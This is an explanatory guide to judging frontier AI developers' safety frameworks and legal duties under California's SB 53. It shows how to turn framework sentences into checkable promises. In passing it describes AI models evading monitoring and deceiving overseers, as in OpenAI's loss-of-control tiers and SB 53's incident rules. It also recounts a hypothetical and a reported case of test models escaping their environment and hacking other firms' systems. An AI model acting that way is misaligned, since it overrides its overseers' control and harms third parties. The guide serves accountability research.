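# How to tell whether AI developers keep their safety commitments and legal duties, and how to report a gap in public

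## What AI developers have promised, and the three yardsticks for judging them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions across the sciences and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. California law defines the term more precisely, by the amount of computing used to train a model.

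Since 2023, AI developers have made public promises about how they will handle the dangers of their models. These dangers include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Developers made some of these promises in statements brokered by governments and others in their own policies. Since 2025, lawmakers have turned some of the promises into legal duties. Anyone judging a developer's conduct can therefore check it against several documents, whose requirements sometimes differ.

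### How a safety framework works

Developers make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023. The purpose, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is to keep the risks of building and releasing advanced models "at an acceptable level".

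A framework is built around an if-then rule. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone without laboratory training make a dangerous virus. Before training the model, the developer writes down a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers further duties. For example, the threshold might be that novices using the model plan the necessary steps much better than novices with only a search engine. After training, the developer runs that comparison. If the model makes no difference, the developer can release it as planned. If it makes a large difference, the developer must first add safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk. It might build a filter that blocks requests about dangerous pathogens and tighten security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model, which a thief could run without any filter). Testers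 then try to get round the filter, and the developer releases the model only if they fail.

This arrangement is attractive because the developer decides how it will respond before it knows the result, and before anyone has announced a launch date or promised the model to customers.

Real frameworks cover more than the example does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, with responses that range from limiting access to pausing development. Real tests are also less conclusive than the one in the example. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon, though no test had shown that they would.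 The developers acted on their own doubt, which is harder for an outsider to check than a test score.

### The promises, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced the first set of joint promises, which were voluntary commitments from seven companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

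The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight pledges. Some are concrete, such as the companies' promises to conduct internal and external red-teaming (testers attack a model to find out how it fails) for all major releases, protect unreleased weights, and publish a report on each significant new model that includes the safety tests. Others are hard to break, such as the pledge to "prioritize" research on societal risks. Pledges about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than "any currently released models", and the text doesn't specify whether "currently" means July 2023 or the day of each later release. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but nobody was assigned to check whether they kept them.

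Ten months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and Samsung from South Korea. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. With this agreement, many companies promised to have safety frameworks, which until then only a few had made a practice of. Under the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an unofficial copy, each signatory undertakes to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. It must assess risks before release and across the model's life, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain how it will keep risks below them. If it cannot,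 it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That last clause is the strongest in any of the joint promises. But each company decides when it applies, because the signatories agreed to go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. Companies are to draw on outside evaluators and governments for results and advice "as appropriate", and must explain how outsiders take part in checking their adherence, "if at all". The signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons.

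A government body could in principle have done some of the checking. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a report by Politico that three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. This is only a press report. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

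By November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least twelve companies with a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic had published the first version of its framework in September 2023. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six Seoul signatories without a framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), though some may have published one since.

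Some of this has since become law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act now places duties on providers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance.

Federal policy in the United States has stayed voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, as Newsday (2026) reported. The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and in September a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release it. Without access to the framework, outside monitors can't check companies' conduct against it.

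On 29 September 2026 came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page long, which President Trump signed with the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia and with OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The longest quotations of the wording are in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company undertakes to:

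- run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and to fix what does not;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company deals with the problems.

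This time there are checkers, but each company hires or appoints its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. None of the four undertakings obliges a company to publish what the auditor finds, and no one can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) treated enforcement as an open question.

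CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since set dates for carrying out the accord. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January. Because the review is only an aim, a company that misses that date can still say it tried to meet it, whereas a company that has not hired an auditor by the end of December will have missed a deadline.

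### Three yardsticks

An observer can judge a company's conduct against what it promised, what the law requires, and what the public can reasonably expect. A company can meet one of these standards and fail another, and an invented case helps show how.

A developer, Larch, releases a model in March. Its framework contains the biology rule described above, and Larch follows it. The model crosses the threshold, so Larch builds a filter, and the filter survives testing. The framework also promises a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, "shortly after" release. Larch publishes one three weeks later. In a blog post the year before, Larch's chief executive had promised outside testers two weeks with every new model, but this time they got four days. During testing, the model got out of its closed test environment and read files on another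 firm's server. Larch told only that firm.

Larch kept its promise on biology. It arguably kept its promise on the system card too, but it broke the law if the law that applies to it requires a report by the day of release. Larch broke a clear promise about outside testers, but it did nothing illegal if no statute requires outside testing. If neither the framework nor any statute covers accidents during testing, Larch broke no promise and no law over the server, but most people would still say that a company whose model has entered someone else's computer should tell the public.

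A gap is any shortfall of conduct against a promise, a legal duty or a reasonable public expectation, so all three shortfalls are gaps. Only the late report and the shortened testing are breaches, because only in those cases did Larch fail to meet a clear promise or legal duty that applied to it. Confusing the two does harm, whether a critic or a company does it. A critic who calls the silence about the server a broken promise is wrong, and Larch can say so and ignore the rest of the criticism. A company that answers every criticism by saying it obeyed the law may be telling the truth without addressing the criticism.

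The yardsticks also affect one another. If the chief executive's two weeks had been in the framework that SB 53 requires, the four days could have been a legal matter as well. Even a promise in a blog post may carry some legal weight. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company that breaks its public commitments could face the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, under the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. This is a law firm's reading, not a ruling, but the agency had treated broken public promises that way before.

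Public expectation is the loosest yardstick, so it needs firmer support than the critic's own opinion, which official statements can provide. For example, the White House wrote in its preamble to the 2023 commitments, separately from the eight pledges, that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before releasing them to the public.

### The self-assessment problem

Larch wrote the threshold, ran the comparison and decided that the filter was good enough. Most real frameworks also leave these three jobs to the developer, which makes it, in Business Standard's phrase, "both the creator and primary assessor of its technology". Gaps are likely even if everyone is honest, because each job calls for judgement and all three are under the same commercial pressure.

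A threshold worded as "much better than novices with a search engine" could mean twice as good or ten times as good. Bengio and colleagues report that the field lacks clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or for linking capabilities to it, so many thresholds stay implicit and can be inferred only from what the company chose to do. If a company decides what its threshold means after seeing the test results, it is unlikely to conclude that it has crossed it.

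Testing can also mislead without anyone falsifying results. A test shows only what a model did under the conditions tried, so a half-hearted attempt to draw out its abilities gives a low score that looks just like safety. Developers have an incentive to stop early, because more testing can delay a launch but can't bring it forward. Outsiders will struggle to notice weak testing, because published evaluation reports tend to omit the details needed to interpret the results. Bengio and colleagues also cite an OECD analysis of twenty organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

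Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release, and no safeguard stops everything. In figures that developers reported up to mid-2025, attackers who had ten attempts at a prompt injection (an input crafted to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded about half the time. The company that makes the decision also earns the revenue, and the abilities that cause concern are often the ones that customers pay for. For example, a model that writes excellent code is also better at breaking into computers.

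Three developers added biological safeguards in 2025 on their own judgement and without proof of danger, which suggests that self-assessment does not always favour the company. This evidence is limited because the account of what the tests showed comes from the developers themselves. More broadly, companies kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

There is still a serious case for letting companies write the rules. They know their systems best, because they see a model months before anyone else does and know which tests it can pass by luck and which safeguards will break when customers start to use it. The technology also moves faster than legislatures do. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026, and no parliament revises a statute at that rate. However, a company can weaken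 a rule as quickly as it can improve one. While nobody knows which approach works best, we can also learn from a dozen companies trying different ones.

These arguments support letting the company write the rule, and perhaps run most of the tests, but they are much weaker support for letting it judge the result. Establishing that the testers had four days instead of two weeks takes no special knowledge of Larch's model. Judging whether the filter is good enough does take expertise, but an outside evaluator with proper access can acquire it. The external auditor in the 2026 accord is a step towards separating the job of writing the rule from the job of judging the result. An auditor whom the company hires, and who reports to its board, can catch honest mistakes, but it is less clear that such an auditor could stop a release that management wanted. If the auditor and management disagreed, the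 public might never hear of it.

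## Turning a written commitment into something that can be checked

Larch's chief executive had promised outside testers two weeks, so it was easy to judge the four days they got. Few sentences in real safety frameworks contain a number like that, and many are not promises at all. An observer has to work out which sentences are commitments, and what would count as keeping them, before looking at what the company did. This work is slow and mostly clerical. People who skip it tend to accuse companies of breaking promises they never made, and to overlook actual breaches.

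### From document to promise

Companies revise these documents often and sometimes without notice, so the first step is to save a copy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that a company had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, changing the text but not the version number. Two of the nine changes altered the company's commitments. Two people who downloaded "the framework" a month apart could hold different texts. A usable record consists of the file, its web address and the date of download, preferably with a second copy at the Internet Archive, where Zhu recovered fourteen files. Zhu also computed a hash for each file, a short string of characters that changes if the file is altered at all.

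The next step is to find the sentences that promise conduct. Under Zhu's rule, a sentence counts if the company is its subject and the verb either commits the company to something or describes a standing practice. Conditional promises count too. The rule excludes definitions, descriptions of risks, accounts of past tests and statements about what other people should do. It makes sense also to count sentences in which the company is not the grammatical subject but is plainly the one that has to act. For example, OpenAI writes that in certain circumstances "the model is not deployed", and only OpenAI can decide not to deploy it. Zhu's own worked examples include a sentence of this kind.

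The observer then splits each promise into six parts: who acts, what triggers the duty, what the company will do, by when, to what standard, and with what exceptions. For example, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of making a material update to the framework, giving the changes and the justifications for them. The actor is OpenAI, the trigger is a material update, the action is publishing a changelog, the deadline is 30 days, and the standard is that the changelog must give reasons as well as changes. The word "material" implies an exception for minor edits, but OpenAI does not define which edits are minor.

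An empty slot is worth recording. The words "shortly after" in Larch's promise of a system card barely fill the one for the deadline.

The observer then grades the verb. Zhu ranks verbs in four levels, from strongest to weakest: "must", "will" and "commit to"; "intend", "aim" and "expect"; "may", "could" and "consider"; and "recommend" and "encourage". Zhu also puts plain present-tense statements of practice, such as "we publish", in the top level, reasoning that policy documents normally express standing commitments in the present tense. A company could object that "we publish" describes what it does today and is not a promise about next year. That objection has some force for a voluntary document, but less for one that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

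Two kinds of phrase can change how much a strong verb requires of a company. "Where appropriate" and "as applicable" let the company decide when the verb applies, so they belong in the slot for exceptions. The second kind introduces lists. Zhu treats a list after "including" as guaranteeing every item in it, and a list after "such as" or "for example" as illustration. OpenAI promises to consider additional evidence "such as" red-teaming by human experts and third-party evaluations when it judges whether a model has reached a threshold. On Zhu's reading, OpenAI could release a model that no third party had evaluated without breaking that promise, but the same release would break it if the promise said "including".

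Last, the observer writes down what evidence would show that the company kept or broke its promise. Companies rarely supply this themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that none of the White House commitments specified what conduct would satisfy it, and that its researchers at times disagreed with companies that claimed to have met them. It recommends a standard report in which each company matches its actions to its commitments. Without such a report, observers have to set the conditions themselves. They should say that the conditions are their own and set them before looking at the company's conduct, just as a developer should define its threshold before seeing the test results.

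It may be much easier to show that a company broke a commitment than that it kept one. A leaked memo could reveal that a company released a model it had judged too dangerous, but it is hard to think of a public document that could show it had never done so.

### The method applied to OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Governance Framework serves as its frontier AI framework under California's SB 53 and as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. The word "summary" implies that a fuller text exists, so an outsider who uses the document to list OpenAI's promises under the EU rules may be working from an abridged version.

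The first step is to establish which models OpenAI's commitment covers. OpenAI applies its risk assessment and safeguards to covered models that it has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally". The internal cases concern only risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which means a model evading the people and systems that supervise it. OpenAI does not explain which cases these are. If it built a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers and used it only internally, an outsider could not conclude from the text that OpenAI must assess it for cyber risk. Yet a model can do harm before any customer uses it, as Larch's did when it escaped its test environment.

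The framework's scope is also slightly inconsistent with another of OpenAI's promises. The framework covers models that OpenAI "has deployed", which, read literally, excludes a model that is about to be released. Yet OpenAI promises elsewhere to test models in scope before deployment. The two passages are consistent only if a model comes into scope once OpenAI plans to release it. That reading is reasonable, but an observer who relies on it should say that it is an interpretation.

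#### What OpenAI promises to do with the loss-of-control tiers

For loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers according to how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive:

- At tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of expert humans, and it behaves deceptively only in narrow situations with heavy prompting.
- At tier 2, it is roughly as good as an expert on complex, sustained work, and it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of the reasoning it writes out before it answers.
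- At tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and conceals itself so well that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control.

The second tier combines two abilities that may not develop together. A model could program as well as an expert but be very poor at evading its monitors, and OpenAI does not explain where it would place such a model. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

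OpenAI promises to use its model tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", to test before deployment whether a model may have reached a new tier, and to review the tiers when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The tests use performance levels that OpenAI has set in advance but does not give in the framework. OpenAI assigns no particular safeguard to any tier, so the tiers lack the specific response that an if-then rule would require. If a model reached tier 3, OpenAI would have to take that into account, but nothing in the tier table would oblige it to hold the model back.

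OpenAI also does not promise to publish which tier a model has reached. The closest wording is in the section on model reporting, where OpenAI writes that it records the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which it equates with the transparency reports of SB 53. It adds that it also publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. This can be read as an implied promise, because a model's tier is a result of the assessment, the results go into the report, and the transparency reports under SB 53 are public, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill.

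This argument is too weak to support an accusation. "Details" need not mean every detail, and because OpenAI uses the tiers only where it finds them appropriate and practicable, there may be no tier to report. A system card that omits the tier therefore doesn't breach an explicit promise in this document, though it may fall short of the law or of public expectation. But if OpenAI launched a covered model and published nothing about its assessment of loss of control, that would be hard to reconcile with the promise to publish details.

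#### The rule on remaining risk

The strongest sentence in the framework concerns residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If this risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". The sentence has a clear actor, trigger and action, and no phrase that weakens the verb. But OpenAI gives no number, tier or test result at which risk stops being acceptable. It describes the decision about whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI would clearly break this promise by releasing a model whose risk it had judged unacceptable, but arguably not by releasing one whose risk it had wrongly judged acceptable.

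A companion promise is easier to check. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It does not promise to publish this document, but an investigator with the power to demand papers could ask for it and find out whether it exists.

In the same part of the framework, OpenAI reports that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This sentence begins with "for example" and describes past conduct, so it does not commit OpenAI to being as cautious next time.

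The section on model reporting can be misread in a similar way. OpenAI writes that it "will" determine every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. This commits it only to decide whether to update, and it lists circumstances in which it will not consider an update necessary, including a plan to release a more capable model in less than a month. A report could therefore stay unchanged for a year without breaking the promise.

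The table applies the method to eight passages, starting with the ones that are easiest for an outsider to test.

| What OpenAI writes | Strength | What would show a breach | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a changelog within 30 days of a material update (7.1) | Binding | Two saved copies differ in substance, and no changelog explains the difference after 30 days | Anyone with both copies, though "material" is open to dispute |
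| It publishes "details" of its risk assessments when a model launches (4) | Binding, vague standard | A covered model launches and OpenAI publishes nothing about the assessments | Anyone, if nothing at all appears |
| It does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels (2.5) | Binding, no stated standard | A record that OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable and released the model without further safeguards | Staff, or an investigator with access to documents |
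| It documents why the risk is acceptable (2.5) | Binding | OpenAI has no such document | Staff, or an investigator with access to documents |
| It decides every six months whether to update its model reports (4) | Binding, but only to decide | Six months pass and OpenAI has made no decision | Staff, or an investigator with access to documents |
| It estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" (2.2) | Binding, wide exception | A record that OpenAI thought the tiers appropriate and practicable and did not use them | Hardly anyone |
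| It applies its processes to internal models "in some cases" (1) | No stated trigger | Nothing, unless OpenAI specifies the cases | Nobody |
| It "may" ask outside experts for input (5) | Permissive | Nothing | Nobody |

The two promises that an outsider can test are both about publication, so checking them shows whether OpenAI publishes what it said it would, but very little about whether its models are safe. Only someone inside the company, or someone with legal power to see its files, can check the promises about how OpenAI handles danger. Those promises are still useful, because an employee who knows that management has ignored the rule on remaining risk can point to the exact sentence it broke.

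### Why some companies keep two documents

Besides the Governance Framework, OpenAI has a voluntary safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. Anthropic also has a voluntary document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a legal one, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with the law.

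Both companies explain the split in much the same way, saying that the law defines the risk differently than they do. In the Governance Framework, systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic also says it wants to keep the policy focused on its central measures rather than expand it to cover every obligation it faces.

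Both companies also want to be able to go further than the law. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to reflect what it believes best practices should be, even where they differ from regulatory requirements.

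Keeping the legal document separate from the voluntary policy also lets a company promise more in the policy. If every sentence of the policy could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably take out the ambitious ones. Neither company makes this argument for the split in its announcement.

Anthropic's two documents also differ in the risks they cover. Anthropic lists three areas for the Responsible Scaling Policy: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Compliance Framework, which is the legal document, also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation.

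#### What the voluntary document adds

In a policy it calls voluntary, Anthropic makes some promises that an outsider can check with a calendar. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. Each report must describe the position on a date no more than 30 days before publication, and Anthropic will disclose the existence of each redaction. Anthropic also promises to discuss in these reports whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, which is close to the promise about tiers that is missing from OpenAI's Governance Framework. So a company can make such a promise, at least in a voluntary policy.

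The same policy contains many statements that a careless reader could mistake for promises. Its main table lists Anthropic's own plans beside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations begin "a frontier developer should", and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Applying the rule about grammatical subjects prevents a reader from quoting that column as Anthropic's promise. Another document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", although it does commit to reporting whether it met them.

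Even when a company says it "will" do something, the commitment can depend on the company's own judgement. Anthropic says it will have an outsider review any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, its board or the trust that helps oversee the company decide whether a report is significantly redacted. An observer who knows that no review took place therefore still doesn't know whether a review was required.

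#### Whether the legal document is thinner

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that the split lets a company choose which of its promises are legally enforceable. The Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns on AI companies' conduct and tracks changes to their policies, published the article. Gallagher calls the Compliance Framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The Compliance Framework is enforceable but "vague and discretionary", and no regulator enforces the detailed commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy. On this view, an independent audit would not help much, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against the Compliance Framework would probably find that it had complied.

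The timing makes the criticism somewhat stronger. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of existing practice that the law would formalise, but it then wrote a different document to comply with the law. In February 2026 it issued version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

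Anthropic describes the Compliance Framework more favourably, saying that much of it grew out of practices the company had followed for years and that it explains the company's approach to safeguards as well as its tiers. This does not contradict Gallagher's central point, because an explanation of an approach is not necessarily a binding rule. Zhu found that the framework also commits Anthropic to publishing a changelog, which goes beyond what the Californian statute requires.

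OpenAI's Governance Framework appeared after the events Gallagher discusses, but it has the feature Gallagher criticises, since no tier has its own safeguard. The companies' reasons explain why they need a second document, but not why it should leave out the link between tiers and safeguards. A company can use the law's definition of catastrophic risk and still write that it will not release a tier 3 model until certain safeguards have passed a test. The better defence is that nobody yet knows which safeguards will work at tier 3, so a company that wrote them into a legal document now might bind itself to the wrong ones. That is a good reason for caution about the highest tiers, but it is much less convincing for the lower ones, where companies already use safeguards.

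Because of this split, an observer needs to collect promises from both documents and record the source of each, since the legal consequences of a breach may differ. The documents also use different scales. When it revised the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings under that framework with each frontier model release. Those findings use the levels High and Critical, whereas the Governance Framework uses tiers 1 to 3 and doesn't explain how to convert between the two scales. A system card that rates a model High in cybersecurity may therefore fully keep the voluntary promise while leaving readers unable to tell which tier applies.

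Saving copies also matters for the legal documents. Zhu reports that the changelog of Anthropic's Compliance Framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal where it publishes the document. Readers who didn't keep the earlier texts can read Anthropic's account of the changes but can't check it.

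## What the law requires of frontier developers

California's SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow its Compliance Framework, so the company's withdrawn texts matter more than old versions of a voluntary policy would. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the statute. Anyone about to accuse a company of breaking the law should read the statute first, because a press summary can make the duties sound broader than they are.

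### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

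Outsiders can't measure how much computing power went into a model, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish the figure. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, and it must consider whether people outside a company could verify that they apply. For now, the best evidence that the law covers a developer is often the developer's own conduct, because one that publishes a framework to comply with SB 53 has more or less conceded the point.

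Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not meet this definition.

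### How a promise becomes a legal duty

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards should apply once a model reaches one. A developer could apparently meet the requirement to describe its approach to outside assessors by writing that it seldom uses them.

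SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its own frontier AI framework, which makes the commitments in that framework legally binding. For example, OpenAI promises in its Governance Framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. SB 53 has no such rule of its own, but because the promise is in OpenAI's frontier AI framework, OpenAI would break California law if it judged a model's remaining risk unacceptable and released it anyway. The Attorney General could then seek a civil penalty. If the promise appeared only in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, the Attorney General would need another law to act against the same release.

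This gives a promise more force but doesn't add to what the company promised. OpenAI writes that it "may" ask outside experts for input, so it wouldn't break that commitment by not asking. But if Larch had copied its chief executive's two-week figure into its framework, anyone could have demonstrated a violation by checking the dates, so its lawyers had a good reason to leave the number out.

Comparing a framework with the statute can also show what the framework omits. OpenAI's promises about internal models cover only the risk of "circumventing oversight mechanisms". In SB 53, that phrase follows the word "including", as one example of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law requires a developer to describe how it manages such risk in general. A critic could therefore argue that OpenAI has covered the example and omitted the other risks. OpenAI could reply that the law requires only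 a description of its approach, which it has given. The critic's reading fits the wording better, but a court might accept OpenAI's answer.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law doesn't require the new version to be as strong as the old one, or the old one to stay online. Read literally, the rule lets a company adopt a weaker policy, release a model under it, and tell the public some weeks later. OpenAI has promised to list the changes as well as the reasons, which goes slightly further than the statute, and it now has a legal duty to keep that promise.

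### Reports on new models and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to fulfil their frameworks. A system card that contains the required information is enough.

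So if Larch is a large developer, it broke the law by publishing its system card three weeks after release, unless it had already published the same information elsewhere. This is the easiest duty in SB 53 to check, because you only need to compare the release date with the publication date.

The content is harder to judge. If OpenAI placed a model in one of its loss-of-control tiers during an assessment, the summary should probably include that result, but the company could argue that a summary may leave it out. A developer that used no outside evaluators can satisfy the item on them by saying so. It may also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

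A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments to the bill removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

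### Incidents

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines, because it excludes a great deal. Four kinds of event count:

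- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

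Under the statute, the rule covers property damage from loss of control only if the damage is large enough to count as a catastrophe. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarised the rule more broadly, as covering loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages".

This mattered in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the law's disclosure rules did not cover the incident and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. A hack that injures nobody can meet the first three definitions only if it does more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth doesn't require injury, so it is easier to argue that it applies, but it does require that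 the developer was deceived and that catastrophic risk demonstrably rose. Larch's escape, in which a model read another firm's files, would probably not be covered by the law either.

The legislature chose this narrow scope. Its analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for break-ins to other organisations' systems.

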